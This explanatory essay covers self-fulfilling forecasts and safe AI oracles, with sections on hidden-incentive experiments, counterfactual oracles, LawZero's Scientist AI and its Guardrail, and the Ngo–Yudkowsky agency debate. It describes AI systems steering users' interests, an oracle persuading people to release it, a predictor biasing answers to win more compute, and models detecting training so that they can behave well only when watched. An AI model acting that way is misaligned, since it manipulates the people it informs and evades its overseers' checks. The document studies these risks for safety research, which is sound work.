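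In *Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift*, Krueger, Maharaj and Leike (2020) tested whether learning systems would change their own future data to get better scores. They called an incentive hidden if a system does not act on it, even though doing so would improve performance, and they wanted to know which training methods keep such incentives hidden.

In the first test, a model repeatedly predicted two random numbers that each averaged zero, so the best honest prediction for both was zero. But whenever the model predicted more than 0.5 for the second number, the first number stopped varying on the next turn, which made it trivial to predict. The model could therefore accept a slightly larger error now to make its future task easier.

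Under ordinary training, the models almost never made the false prediction. The researchers then added population-based training, in which many models learn side by side. After each interval, the method replaces the worst 20% of the models with copies from the best 20% and randomly varies their training settings. Many populations learned to make the false prediction, especially large populations with short intervals. Performance was still measured by accuracy, but the selection step favoured models whose earlier predictions had made their later work easier.

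The second test used reinforcement learning. On each turn an agent could cooperate, losing half a point immediately but gaining a full point on the next turn. Training counted only the current reward, so a short-sighted agent should never cooperate. Population-based training again revealed the hidden incentive. Q-learning, a simpler method with no outer selection, also failed in three of five runs, with agents cooperating 80–90% of the time. This is probably because an agent that cooperates now usually cooperated on the previous turn too, so cooperation appears to go together with high rewards.

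Krueger and colleagues tried to fix this with context swapping, which rotates the models through separate copies of the environment, so that when one model makes its environment easier, the next model benefits. This brought the unwanted behaviour close to the normal level in both tests, although agents in small populations with very short intervals still cooperated up to 20% of the time.

The third experiment simulated a news service that predicted which article each user would click. Showing an article increased a user's interest in its topic, and users who disliked the top article became less likely to return. Over 20 trials, population-based training raised accuracy faster, but it changed users' interests faster and further. After a few hundred steps, the audience usually consisted of a single type of user. Context swapping did not work here. Among models with the same accuracy, the extra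 change in interests from population-based training appeared only above 60% accuracy, so weaker predictors did not seem able to exploit the incentive.

The researchers built the chance to change the data into every environment, and their recommender was a one-layer network, so we cannot infer from these results how often a large commercial model would change its data. But they show that developers can introduce steering without changing the goal they score the model on. A company that runs twenty forecasting models and keeps copying the most accurate ones also applies an outer selection step.

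### The counterfactual oracle

Armstrong and O'Rorke (2017), in *Safe Uses of AI Oracles*, proposed removing the incentive by rewarding an oracle only when nobody reads its answer, a design they call a counterfactual oracle. They made the deliberately pessimistic assumption that the oracle is arbitrarily intelligent and that at least one of its possible answers would persuade people to release it and let it collect the maximum reward.

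For the bank, the design works as follows:

1. The newspaper asks for the chance that the bank will fail this month, and the oracle writes an answer.
2. A random device decides whether to erase it. Say the chance of erasure is 1%.
3. In the other 99% of cases, the oracle receives a reward of zero and shuts down. Only then does the newspaper publish the answer.
4. After an erasure, no person ever sees the answer. An automatic system stores it, waits until the end of the month, checks whether the bank failed and gives the oracle its score.

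The reward is

*R* = *I*<sub>E</sub> · *S*(*F*, *o*).

Here *o* is the oracle's answer and *F* is the quantity it predicts, which for the bank is 1 if it fails and 0 if it survives. *S* is a proper scoring rule. *E* is the erasure event, and *I*<sub>E</sub> equals 1 if it happens and 0 if it doesn't. The expected reward is therefore the chance of erasure times the expected score after an erasure. The oracle can't change the chance of erasure, so its best answer is the one that maximises the expected score after an erasure. Because *S* is proper, that answer is the expected value of *F* given an erasure, written 𝔼(*F* | *E*).

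The answer also cannot affect *F* in these cases, because nobody reads it, so 𝔼(*F* | *E*, *o*) = 𝔼(*F* | *E*) for every *o*. This restores McCarthy's assumption in exactly the cases that count towards the reward. The oracle predicts what would happen if its answer stayed secret, although people use the prediction when the answer is public.

Suppose the bank fails 10% of the time when the newspaper publishes no forecast. An answer of 10% then has an expected reward of 0.01 × (−0.325), or about −0.003. An answer of 98% still causes a run when people read it, but the oracle is scored only when its answer is erased. In that case there is no run, and the answer is badly wrong nine times out of ten. Its expected reward is 0.01 × (0.10 ln 0.98 + 0.90 ln 0.02), or about −0.035, almost eleven times worse. Changing the chance of erasure would scale both rewards by the same factor, so 10% would remain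 the best answer.

Armstrong and O'Rorke tested the idea on a small neural network that predicted the profits of 26 imaginary companies. When nobody saw the prediction, the profits ranged from 0 to 25. When people saw it, a company earned 70% of its normal profit plus 60% of the predicted profit. The network learned only from erasures, and its error in those cases fell to zero.

The network's predictions were still wrong when they were made public. It correctly predicted that one company would earn 6 if no one read the forecast, but the company earned 7.8 when the forecast was published. The self-consistent prediction was 10.5, because 70% of 6 plus 60% of 10.5 is 10.5. The counterfactual oracle thus loses some accuracy when people read its answers, but in return it has no incentive to influence what happens.

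### Limits of the design

A counterfactual oracle works well for warnings. If it gives a 40% chance that a bank will fail when nobody reads the forecast, a regulator can read the forecast and step in to prevent the failure. The forecast then looks wrong even though it was useful. The design is much less useful for predicting what will happen once people follow the oracle's advice. Suppose the regulator asks it to write a rescue plan and predict the result. When the answer is erased, nobody can carry out the plan, so the oracle is scored on what happens to the bank without a rescue. Armstrong and O'Rorke give a medical example in which asking whether a treatment will work is useful only if somebody tests the treatment when the answer is erased.

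Erasures also carry a risk, because in a month when the bank is in real danger, a 1% chance of erasure is a 1% chance that the regulator gets no warning. Lowering that chance would give the oracle less to learn from. Even at 1%, with the bank failing in 10% of months, the oracle would learn from only about one failure per thousand questions. The designers can get more from each erasure by asking about many banks at once and adding up the scores, as long as nobody reads any of the answers. They could also train the model on past records first, but they would still have to keep real forecasts secret to check its performance on current questions.

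Using several oracles can bring performative effects back. Suppose a second newspaper has its own oracle and its own random device. When the first oracle's answer disappears, people will still read the second one's answer 99% of the time. Each oracle is then predicting a world that the other influences. Neither has an incentive to manipulate people through its own answer, but their training may still draw them both towards a forecast that becomes true because people believe it. If the newspapers share one random device, both answers disappear together, but sharing it requires cooperation between competitors who may not even know about each other's systems.

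The same problem arises if the newspaper reacts to an erasure by asking again. The first oracle may expect this and predict what will happen after people read the second answer. Armstrong and O'Rorke therefore rule out putting an erased question to another oracle. A missing forecast may also influence people who are used to getting one every month, and it could worry depositors more than an announcement of 10% would.

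Asking questions regularly raises a further difficulty, because when the newspaper erases the June forecast, people have still read the one from May. This does no harm if each oracle tries to maximise only its own month's score. But suppose developers keep the model with the best total score over several years. A model whose published answer caused a bank run in May could easily answer an erased question about the same bank in June. The formula gives no reward for the May answer, but selection on the total score could still favour the model that gave it, just as population-based training favoured models that made their later tasks easier. The designers would have to keep each month's score from rewarding what the model did in earlier months.

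Finally, the reward depends on equipment that the oracle must not be able to influence: the random device, the secret store for erased answers and the system that checks the outcome. The formula also describes what training rewards, which may not be exactly what a trained model pursues. These problems are separate from performative prediction, but the proof that the best answer is 𝔼(*F* | *E*) doesn't solve them. LawZero's design is meant to remove the incentive in a different way, partly through questions about what would follow if somebody intervened to bring an event about. Armstrong and O'Rorke's other design, the low-bandwidth oracle, restricts the answers to a short list.

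### AI forecasters in 2026

When Armstrong and his co-authors published their paper on oracles in 2012, no general AI forecaster was good enough for many people to rely on it. This has changed quickly. The forecasting site Metaculus runs a seasonal competition, the Metaculus Cup, open to both people and machines. In summer 2025, a bot built on Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro came 37th of 551, according to *AI forecasting in 2026*. A year later, an AI won the Cup for the first time, the Hindustan Times reported in September 2026. Shortly before that competition ended, bots held five of the top ten places, according to *Tetlock Among the Machines* (de Neufville, 2026).

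Metaculus also compares bots with professional forecasters in a series called FutureEval. *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) reported that a team of ten professionals beat a team of the ten best bots by an average of 0.26 points per question, a difference far too small to be statistically significant. The professionals had led by 20.03 points in the second quarter of 2025 and by 1.25 in spring 2026. Four of the ten professionals still beat every bot individually. On another test, ForecastBench, the Forecasting Research Institute found in July 2026 that AI models had probably reached parity with superforecasters, people with an exceptional forecasting record (*AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench*).

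Performative effects are likely to matter more as people start using these systems to make decisions. Several startups already sell AI forecasts on subjects such as stock prices and the reopening of the Strait of Hormuz, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *Startups are betting on AI to predict the future*. One customer's private forecast will usually have little effect on a market, but thousands of investors who receive the same forecast may move the price themselves.

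Current AI forecasters may be worse at predicting such effects than their tournament results suggest. An oracle that chooses its answer for its effect has to estimate what would happen after each possible announcement. This requires conditional forecasts, which estimate how likely one event is if another happens. Alexander (2026) reports in *The AI Forecasting Agenda* that the Forecasting Research Institute tested AI models on conditional questions in about late 2025 and found that they did significantly worse than on ordinary ones. The experts he spoke to thought the models were still worse at this than top superforecasters, but expected them to improve gradually.

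Conditional forecasts can also mislead about causes. A bank may be more likely to fail after a pessimistic forecast because the forecaster noticed real trouble, because the forecast frightened depositors, or both. Past records are usually not enough to distinguish these explanations. Researchers at the institute are therefore using Freeciv, a strategy game in which they can reload a saved position, change one thing and see how the results differ. Alexander reports that at least one company already tries to make causal forecasts by combining many conditional ones, but nobody has studied how well this works. Customers want causal forecasts so they can predict the effects of their decisions. An oracle could also use them to predict the effects of its own announcements.

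## Training a predictor that has no stake in the outcome

A counterfactual oracle has no incentive to manipulate people because nobody reads the answers that count towards its reward. The Scientist AI is an attempt to train a predictor that lacks this incentive even if people read every answer. It is the most developed current design for an AI that reasons without acting.

Yoshua Bengio, a computer scientist who shared the 2018 Turing Award, proposed the Scientist AI with twelve co-authors in a 2025 paper, *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks*. That June he launched LawZero in Montreal with $40 million from philanthropic backers, according to Be Giant's *How to keep AI in check?*. Bengio, Richardson and colleagues gave the detailed safety argument in mid-2026 in *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor*. They traced the danger of current models to "implicit agency",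 goal-directed behaviour that no designer specified. They argue that a language model picks up human drives by imitating human writing, and that reinforcement learning then rewards it for how its words affect the people who rate them. The Scientist AI is meant to avoid both problems.

The design has four parts:

- Contextualization rewrites the training text so that it records who said what.
- A Predictor gives the probability that a statement is true.
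- An Explainer proposes hidden causes for the Predictor to evaluate.
- A Scaffold of ordinary code decides which answers to release. It uses a Guardrail, a check that withholds an answer if its estimated risk of harm is too high.

### From a newspaper column to a probability

Suppose a columnist writes, "The bank is short of cash." An ordinary language model learns to continue such text, so it may repeat the claim if enough people make it. Contextualization turns the sentence into "On 3 June, a columnist wrote that the bank is short of cash", which is true even if the bank has plenty of cash. Bengio and his co-authors call such a record a communication act, and most ordinary text is converted into this form. They reserve a different form, factual syntax, for direct measurements, program outputs and proved theorems, and also for hypotheses whose truth the Predictor has to estimate.

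The bank's shortage of cash is now a latent variable, a property of the world that nobody observed directly but that may explain what people observed. The Predictor is trained to approximate its Bayesian posterior, the probability that results from combining a prior with all the evidence. In symbols, the target is

*P*<sub>n</sub>(*y* | *x*) = *P*<sub>0</sub>(*y* | *x*, *D*<sub>n</sub>).

Here *y* is the statement, *x* is any context given with it, *D*<sub>n</sub> is the dataset of *n* records, and *P*<sub>0</sub> is a broad prior that favours simpler explanations.

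Say 5% of banks like this one are short of cash. The columnist would write her sentence 60% of the time if it were true, and 10% of the time if it were a false rumour. The posterior probability that the bank is short of cash is then

(0.05 × 0.60) / (0.05 × 0.60 + 0.95 × 0.10) = 0.24.

If two other newspapers reprint the column without checking it, the probability should stay at 24%, because they would have reprinted it whether or not the claim was true. A model that treated the reprints as independent evidence would raise it to 92%. Fornasiere and colleagues give the example of an internet flooded with claims that the Earth is flat. After contextualization, each claim is evidence about the people who make it, and need not make the model more likely to agree with them.

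The Explainer looks for possible causes of the column. It must include the possibility that the claim is true, and it may add others, such as the columnist having bet against the bank's shares. This makes the Predictor estimate whether claims are true even in subjects like politics, where the dataset contains few verified facts. Otherwise, the Predictor could do well in training by modelling only what people say.

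The Predictor can answer a further question, such as whether the bank will fail this month, either directly or by averaging over the Explainer's proposals. If banks that are short of cash fail 35% of the time and others fail 2% of the time, the average is

0.24 × 0.35 + 0.76 × 0.02 ≈ 0.10.

Training penalises inconsistent probabilities, so the direct answer should also be about 10%. Fornasiere and colleagues argue that the Explainer, which they call a generator, does not need to be neutral. It may produce misleading or self-serving arguments, because the Predictor evaluates each statement in them. But the Explainer still determines which statements the Predictor evaluates, and leaving out an important cause could distort the average.

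### What the training may not reward

Contextualization would not help much if developers then rewarded the Predictor for how its published forecasts turned out. The design therefore requires consequence invariance, the property that no training signal depends on what a model's deployed predictions cause. Bengio and colleagues apply this to the score used in training, to each update of the network, and to the choice of which saved version to keep. It forbids several common practices:

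- reinforcement learning from human feedback
- reinforcement learning on the accuracy of published forecasts
- choosing between saved versions by their errors after release
- training the model to maximise its own expected accuracy in the future

The last practice is dangerous even though it involves no contact with the world. As Bengio (2025) explained in *Disentangling Agency & Predictive Power Without Solving ELK*, a predictor that models the effects of its own answers could reduce its future errors by giving biased answers that lead engineers to provide more computing power.

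Developers can still teach the Predictor to predict the consequences of forecasts by training it on records of what earlier forecasts caused. If its own forecast starts a bank run, they can add that event to the data for a later round of training. This leaves a slower feedback loop, because the next Predictor learns from a world that the last one influenced. If developers also keep only the designs whose published forecasts did well, they reintroduce the selection that the training method forbids.

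Bengio and colleagues also define the property mathematically. Let σ be a relabelling of possible futures that leaves the past and all prior probabilities unchanged, such as swapping heads and tails in every future coin toss. A Predictor *Q* is consequence-invariant if

*Q*(*y* | *x*) = *Q*(σ*y* | σ*x*)

for every such σ. It cannot favour one outcome over another that differs only in its label.

In the paper's example, a marker moves one step left or right along a number line each turn. If the Predictor announces a chance between 25% and 75% that the next step will be to the right, that becomes the true chance. All these forecasts are accurate, so accuracy alone would not stop a Predictor from steering the marker to +5. To do this from either side of zero, it would have to favour steps to the right at both +3 and −3. But left and right are mirror images, so a consequence-invariant Predictor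 that favours right at +3 must favour left equally strongly at −3. It therefore cannot steer the marker to +5 from both sides. It could still steer the marker to 0, which is its own mirror image, and the paper acknowledges this gap.

The exact relationship between the practical ban and the mathematical property has not yet been worked out. The property is also hard to check by querying a trained network, so developers would have to build it into the training procedure.

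### Asking what an answer would do

A Predictor that ignored its own influence would often be wrong. Consider the bank from the previous section, which fails 10% of the time after a published forecast of 10%, and 98% of the time after a forecast of 98%. LawZero's approach is to ask the Predictor about each possible answer separately: what is the chance that the bank fails if the newspaper publishes 10%, and what is it if the newspaper publishes 98%? Each question has the form

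*Q*(*y* | *x*, do(*Q̃* = *q*)),

where *Q̃* is the published answer and "do" means that somebody sets it to *q* from outside.

The "do" separates the effect of a forecast from the evidence behind it. If somebody else fixed the announcement at 98%, it is not evidence about the bank's accounts and matters only because of how depositors react. Setting *Q̃* may therefore change the Predictor's probabilities for future events, but not for past ones.

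Each of these questions has one correct answer. The Predictor does not choose *q*, and no training signal reaches it through the published answer, so it is never rewarded for preferring the forecast that makes the bank easier to predict.

The Scaffold chooses instead. It looks for values that satisfy

*q* = *Q*(*y* | *x*, do(*Q̃* = *q*)),

which are the self-consistent answers, here 10% and 98%. If there are none, it can use the value that comes closest. If there are several, Bengio and colleagues require it to follow explicit rules that people can audit, such as choosing the answer with the lowest predicted risk of harm. For the bank, this would be 10%.

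Fornasiere and colleagues had earlier suggested a rule that ignores consequences, such as picking the least certain answer. That rule would also select 10%, because 98% is closer to certainty. But if the self-consistent answers were 1% and 50%, it would select 50% and make the bank much more likely to fail. The rule based on harm would select 1%, but it makes the Scaffold steer events deliberately. Its goal is written in code that people can read, whereas an oracle trained on its published forecasts may acquire a goal that nobody wrote down. *Unbiased Canonical Set-Valued Oracles Via Lattice Theory* (2026) notes that the design moves the problem of multiple answers from the Predictor to the Scaffold, and proposes oracles that return a set of answers instead.

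This depends on the Predictor answering the "what if" questions accurately, which Fornasiere and colleagues call an open problem. If the newspaper publishes 10%, nobody learns what would have happened if it had published 98%. Bengio and colleagues suggest generating practice questions from small causal models and setting up toy situations in which forecasts affect their own outcomes.

### The Guardrail

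Before releasing an answer, the Scaffold uses the Predictor to estimate how much releasing it would raise the risk of a harmful event *H*, which people specify in ordinary language. It measures this increase as a change in log-odds, ln(*p*/(1 − *p*)), where *p* is the probability of *H*.

Let *H* be a run on the bank. Suppose its probability is 2% if the newspaper publishes nothing, 2.5% if it publishes a forecast of 10%, and 98% if it publishes a forecast of 98%. The 10% forecast raises the log-odds by about 0.23 and the 98% forecast by about 7.8. If the limit is 0.5, the Guardrail allows the first forecast and withholds the second.

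Small increases can add up even when every answer passes the check. If 34 answers each raised the log-odds of a bank run by 0.23, its probability would go from 2% to about 98%. Bengio and colleagues therefore set a second limit, *A*<sub>safe</sub>, for the entire period of use. The design also treats silence as the safe option, but a regulator who receives no forecast may fail to rescue the bank.

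### The safety bound

The same Predictor gives the forecast and estimates its risk. If it underestimates harm in the right places, the Guardrail will let harmful answers through. Bengio and colleagues call a Predictor dangerous if using it behind its own Guardrail would raise the log-odds of *H* by more than *A*<sub>safe</sub>, compared with never answering at all. Their main theorem limits the chance that training produces one:

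Pr(dangerous Predictor) ≤ *C*<sub>bad</sub> × *R*<sub>shell</sub>.

They define these terms by sorting all possible Predictors into narrow bands of loss, which measures how far a Predictor's answers are from the Bayesian posterior. *R*<sub>shell</sub> is the largest share of dangerous Predictors in any band when the networks' weights are still random. *C*<sub>bad</sub> is an upper limit on the factor by which training can multiply a band's dangerous share.

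The total chance of a dangerous Predictor is the average of the dangerous share in each band, weighted by the chance that training lands in that band. No band's share can exceed *C*<sub>bad</sub> × *R*<sub>shell</sub>, so the average cannot exceed it either.

Nobody can compute either number directly for a practical network, so the following values are only illustrations.

| *R*<sub>shell</sub> | *C*<sub>bad</sub> | Upper limit on the chance of a dangerous Predictor |
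|---|---|---|
| 1 in a trillion | 1,000 | 1 in a billion |
| 1 in a million | 1,000 | 1 in 1,000 |
| 1 in a million | 1,000,000 | 1 (no information) |
| 1 in 1,000 | 5,000 | 5 (no information) |

A limit of 1 or more is useless, since every probability is at most 1. This happens if training leads to dangerous Predictors. If all the trained networks in some band are dangerous, *C*<sub>bad</sub> must be at least 1/*R*<sub>shell</sub>, so the product is at least 1.

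Rarity is therefore not enough, because training can make a rare outcome common by rewarding it. Bengio's 2025 talk gave the example of Go. If one move in 100 is good and a player needs about 100 good moves to win, random play wins with probability 0.01<sup>100</sup>, or 10<sup>−200</sup>. Go programs still win regularly because developers train them to win. Consequence invariance is meant to keep *C*<sub>bad</sub> small by removing any similar reward for causing harm.

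The case for a small *R*<sub>shell</sub> is that serious harm usually takes many coordinated errors. Bengio and colleagues imagine a Guardrail for a mental-health chatbot. Severely harming 100 healthy users might require the Guardrail to misjudge 100 critical messages to each user, or 10,000 messages. If 1% of the Predictors in a band make each error, and the errors are independent, the share that makes all 10,000 is 0.01<sup>10,000</sup>, or 10<sup>−20,000</sup>.

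This is an illustration, and the theorem does not assume independence. But independence makes an enormous difference. Suppose one Predictor in a million has a general blind spot for slow manipulation. That single flaw could produce all 10,000 errors, so *R*<sub>shell</sub> would be at least one in a million. Shared flaws like this are plausible because neural networks use the same internal features to answer many questions.

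An appendix gives a more detailed limit for a single band:

exp(*K* + *K*<sup>μ</sup> + ln *N* − *d*Ψ).

The term *d*Ψ measures how rare the harmful patterns of error are, and *N* is the number of such patterns. *K*<sup>μ</sup> measures how much the random starting values favour them, and *K* measures how strongly signals available during training, such as the size of the updates, happen to single them out. If *d*Ψ is 1,000 and the other terms add up to 300, the limit is e<sup>−700</sup>. But *d*Ψ can fall sharply if a network can make the harmful errors with little effect on its loss. If *d*Ψ fell to 200, the limit would be e<sup>100</sup>, which is useless.

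Bengio told the 80,000 Hours podcast in 2026 that the guarantee covers anything a randomly initialised network could not do without incredible luck. This makes the assumption sound easier to satisfy than it is. *R*<sub>shell</sub> depends on the worst band, and the bands with the lowest loss contain only networks that already predict very well. We can't infer much about how many of those networks are dangerous from the incompetence of a typical random network.

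### What is proved and what is assumed

| Claim | Status |
|---|---|
| The exact Bayesian posterior is consequence-invariant | Proved within the mathematical model |
| The chance of a dangerous Predictor is at most *C*<sub>bad</sub> × *R*<sub>shell</sub> | Proved, if *C*<sub>bad</sub> is finite and training reaches only kinds of network that were possible at the start |
| Confident answers that the posterior does not support become rare | Proved, if the Predictor converges to the posterior on the questions people ask |
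| *C*<sub>bad</sub> and *R*<sub>shell</sub> are small | Supported by informal arguments |
| Sentences in factual syntax keep their ordinary meaning | Assumed, but testable |
| The prior and the dataset were not built to steer events | Assumed |
| A Guardrail using the exact posterior would stay within *A*<sub>safe</sub> | Assumed |

The theorem also defines danger by the posterior's estimate of harm, not by the harm that would occur. If the dataset contains no evidence that forecasts can start bank runs, an honest Predictor may approve a forecast that starts one. This matters for the claim in LawZero's *An AI that Predicts but has no Hidden Agenda* (2026), which announced the paper, that accuracy and safety involve no trade-off. The claim concerns hidden goals inside the Predictor, and the announcement excludes deliberate misuse, one-off honest mistakes and larger agents that use the Predictor.

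Researchers could test part of the argument by training many Predictors from different random starts and searching for dangerous ones among those with similar loss. Finding many would show that *R*<sub>shell</sub> is not small, but a search that found none would not prove that *R*<sub>shell</sub> is small, because it might have missed them.

### Objections and replies

A predictor might develop goals even if training never rewards them. In a discussion of *some reasons why a predictor wants to be a consequentialist*, a commenter objected that developers normally fit predictors to past observations rather than confining an existing agent. The reply was that the best-fitting model may itself be a consequentialist, or agent, because agents are more general than collections of rules of thumb. Whether strong reasoning needs goals is disputed, but Bengio and colleagues argue that their theorem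 applies whatever causes a predictor's errors. They say a hidden goal can do serious harm only through a coordinated pattern of wrong answers, which the training score penalises. However, a network that misbehaved only in rare situations might lose very little on that score, so their argument depends on the two unmeasured numbers in the bound.

The network may also contain information that its answers leave out. Alignment researchers call the problem of extracting it eliciting latent knowledge, or ELK. LawZero partly addresses this by expressing hidden causes in ordinary language and letting people ask about them in factual syntax. If the Predictor relies on the possibility that the columnist is lying, that possibility should appear among the Explainer's statements. Bengio argued that, with enough data and computing power, such a system might omit things it could work out, but people could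 trust its confident answers. The 2026 paper acknowledges that some internal information may have no verbal form.

When an audience member at the same talk asked which part of the programme might prove hardest, Bengio mentioned the risk that the latent statements drift in meaning. "The bank is short of cash" might come to mean "people will say that the bank is short of cash", which would explain most newspaper articles equally well. Bengio and colleagues reply that a wrong meaning would fit badly with audits, paraphrases and contradictory reports elsewhere in the data. They suggest testing this with pairs of questions that differ only in whether they ask about a fact or about what someone said.

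The paper lists requirements for contextualization but gives no finished algorithm. Somebody would have to build a system that sorts an enormous amount of text, and its mistakes could teach the Predictor false facts. To limit this, the paper proposes treating doubtful material as communication acts. Bengio told 80,000 Hours that a small percentage of errors should not matter much, and that programs and computer-checked proofs provide plenty of certain facts. These facts mainly serve to teach the Predictor what factual syntax means, so that people can later use that syntax to ask about politics or psychology. It is less clear whether a distinction learned from proofs will carry over to those subjects. If it doesn't, Bengio expects the Predictor to give uncertain answers, which is safer than false confidence but less useful.

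An AI that never acts may also be less useful more broadly, because it can't run experiments or learn by trying things. In the interview, Bengio replied that the Predictor could learn from records of what other agents did and estimate which experiment would be most informative, while the Scaffold could handle searches and other tools. He expects a Scientist AI to be more capable than current models, because learning about causes should help it in unfamiliar situations. The interviewer, Rob Wiblin, doubted this because, if it were true, AI companies would have good reason to invest in the idea. Bengio thought the companies didn't yet understand it and were too busy competing to pay much attention to a different approach. He expects training to cost about as much as it does for ordinary models, although running a full-sized Scientist AI as a monitor would roughly double the computing cost.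 No published comparison between a trained Scientist AI and an ordinary model settles the question.

An honest predictor can also help people do harm. Fornasiere and colleagues would let the public ask only factual questions and would ban questions about how agents behave, such as what an expert chemist would do to make a certain drug. A second copy of the system would filter out other harmful requests. These measures do not restrain whoever controls the system, and Bengio acknowledges that they could remove the Guardrail. He regards this as a political problem that requires international agreements. He now thinks a small group using AI to seize power is probably more likely than AI escaping human control by itself.

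A programmer can easily turn the Predictor into an agent by using it as `predict` in Karnofsky's 2011 loop and replacing `report` with `execute`. LawZero now plans to build such an agent. Bengio warned that a separately trained agent could learn to find actions that the Guardrail wrongly approves. He would therefore train the agent and the Guardrail in one network and keep the agent away from actions whose risk the Predictor cannot estimate reliably. The 2026 theorem does not cover this agent. *AI Safety* (2026) recommends surrounding the Predictor with partly independent checks. For example, if an agent proposes a software patch, the Predictor would estimate the patch's likely effects, but its approval would not be the only safeguard.

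### Experiments by December 2026

According to its list of publications, *Research*, LawZero had not published a trained Scientist AI by late November 2026. The list includes an experiment on existing language models with 8 to 32 billion parameters, the internal numbers that training adjusts. The researchers disturbed a model's internal activity while it processed one sentence, either by blanking out parts of that activity or by adding random noise to it. They then asked the model which sentence they had disturbed. All the models identified it easily, often with perfect accuracy. Developers sometimes use this kind of blanking during training, so the result raises the possibility that a model could detect when it is being trained. It would then be harder to catch a model that behaves well only in training.

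Bengio described two planned tests to 80,000 Hours. In the first, LawZero would train small models, with fewer than about 10 billion parameters, from scratch and compare them with ordinary models of the same size trained on the same data. In the second, it would continue training a larger existing model with the Scientist AI's data and score. The second test is much cheaper, but the mathematical guarantee requires training from scratch. Measurement was a problem in early experiments. The benchmark scores of most open-weight models fell after even a little further training of any kind, probably because their developers had fitted them too closely to the tests. LawZero (2026) announced in July that the chipmaker NVIDIA had donated computing resources to train and evaluate core components at scale.

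In *Latent Coherence*, an independent study, Potash (2026) tested whether current models already have the consistency that LawZero wants to train. He gave seven models short sets of records, such as a news source's past accuracy or a log of machine faults. In separate conversations, he asked for the probability of an event, of each hidden cause, and of the event given each cause. As in the bank example, the direct answer should equal the average over causes, weighted by their probabilities.

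GPT-6.1 Sol and Claude Opus 5.5 came closest, with average gaps of 1.5 and 1.9 percentage points. Claude Haiku 5.5 had the largest average gap, at 0.37 in log-odds, compared with 0.08 and 0.12 for the two leaders. Potash asked some questions in three different wordings to separate unstable answers from persistent inconsistencies, which were substantial in Haiku, Gemini 3.8 Flash and DeepSeek V4-Pro. The gaps were very small on the simplest puzzles that stated every probability in numbers, but some of DeepSeek's persistent errors arose even when every number was given. The gaps were widest when the records gave only verbal descriptions and the event depended on several linked claims. Longer reasoning was not associated with greater consistency.

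Within every model, larger gaps went with larger errors, with rank correlations between 0.40 and 0.62, so a Guardrail could use the gap as a warning sign without knowing the right answer. But the two most consistent models had ordinary commercial training, including the reinforcement learning that LawZero wants to avoid, so consistency on short puzzles like these is weak evidence that a model has no hidden goals.

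## Whether strong reasoning requires pursuing goals

LawZero's plan assumes that a system can reason better than people without favouring any outcome in the world. Richard Ngo, then a researcher at OpenAI, and Eliezer Yudkowsky debated this assumption in writing in September 2021. Ngo thought developers could build systems that understand the world far better than people but are much less agentic. Yudkowsky thought any training that could produce such understanding would, by default, also produce the skills of an agent.

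### Red cars and blue cars

Ngo used "agency" to mean, roughly, large-scale motivations and the ability to pursue them over long periods. He thought humans have so much of it because our ancestors had to survive in a harsh environment and compete with each other, while evolution hardly selected them for science at all. A neural network trained on mathematical problems has a very different history. Ngo therefore expected it to be much easier to build an AI as good at science as Einstein than one equally good at taking over the world.

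He also expected networks to lack abilities that their training does not reward. A system trained on experiments lasting a few hours might analyse the data brilliantly but lose track of what it was doing after a week. He cited as evidence GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 language model, which could do many reasoning tasks but showed little agency.

Yudkowsky replied that hard problems share a structure in which the solver has to find an input whose result scores well. A mathematician looks for a chain of steps that ends in the theorem, and a toolmaker looks for a series of blows that leaves a sharp edge. In his view, training finds general patterns for such searches more easily than a separate solution to each problem. As an analogy, he said that developers can train a system to refuse to drive blue cars, but they can't expect one that drives red cars superbly to be unable to drive blue ones. Natural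 selection rewarded chipping stone axes and outwitting rivals, and the resulting brains could also build nuclear reactors, which selection had never rewarded.

The comparison assumes that the skills are the same. The colour of a car makes no difference to driving it, but manipulating a person takes knowledge of people that proving a theorem does not. Ngo pointed out that people tend to lump abilities together when they don't know how each one works. Yudkowsky agreed that someone who had never heard of eyes and ears might assume any creature able to see could also hear.

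Yudkowsky conceded that his view ruled out very little in principle. He said an expert designer could build a system that could drive only red cars, but he didn't expect ordinary training to find that design first. He thought a superhuman theorem prover without agency was plausible. He also thought an AI that only analysed observations it had no part in producing might be less dangerous than one that designed its own experiments, because designing an experiment means searching for a set-up with particular effects. But he saw no way for such limited systems to stop somebody else from building a dangerous one.

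Ngo was willing to suppose that AIs above some level of intelligence would need general problem-solving patterns that lead them to pursue goals in the world. He thought this level was probably well above human intelligence, in which case less agentic systems could help make later ones safe.

They therefore disagreed mainly about what training tends to produce, and how soon. Yudkowsky suspected that enlarging models like GPT-3 would not be enough to reach general AI. Developers have since built much more capable systems from such models, but they have also added reinforcement learning, so their success doesn't show how capable a model can become through training on prediction alone.

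### Thinking as a series of choices

Even a route planner that has no control over a car must choose which part of the map to examine, which road to try next, whether to fetch newer traffic data, and when to stop searching. In 1991, the computer scientists Stuart Russell and Eric Wefald proposed making such choices based on the value of computation. *Learning to select computations* (2017) defines this as the expected improvement in a decision from doing a calculation and then continuing optimally, minus a penalty for the computing used. An ideal reasoner always does the calculation with the highest value and stops when no calculation has a positive value.

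If the reasoner will act immediately after a calculation *c*, the value is

VOC(*c*) = 𝔼[max<sub>a</sub> *U*(*a* | *b*′)] − max<sub>a</sub> *U*(*a* | *b*) − cost(*c*).

Here *b* is the reasoner's current beliefs and *b*′ is its beliefs after the calculation. *U*(*a* | *b*) is how good it expects action *a* to be, given beliefs *b*.

Suppose the main road to the airport takes 50 minutes. A back road takes 40 minutes if its drawbridge is down and 70 if it is up, and the planner assigns equal probability to each. The back road averages 55 minutes, so without further reasoning the planner would recommend the main road. But it could first use a stored tide table to calculate whether the bridge is down. Half the time it would then recommend the back road, which would take 40 minutes, and half the time the main road, which would take 50, for an average of 45.

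The calculation saves five minutes on average. If it takes one minute, its value is four minutes and the planner should do it. If it takes six, its value is minus one minute and the planner should recommend the main road immediately. A calculation that could only change the estimate for the main road to 49 or 51 minutes is never worth doing, because it wouldn't change the recommendation.

*Improving Human Decision-Making by Discovering Efficient Strategies for Hierarchical Planning* (2021) notes that the value of computation is generally intractable to calculate exactly, so programs approximate it, for example by assuming that thinking will stop after the next step. Deciding what to think about also takes computing. According to *Computing the Value of Computation for Planning* (2018), a good reasoner that perfectly weighs whether each step of thinking is worthwhile will often do worse than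 one that doesn't weigh the steps at all, because both reach the same answer and the second uses less computing. A reasoner that does a moderate amount of weighing can do better than either.

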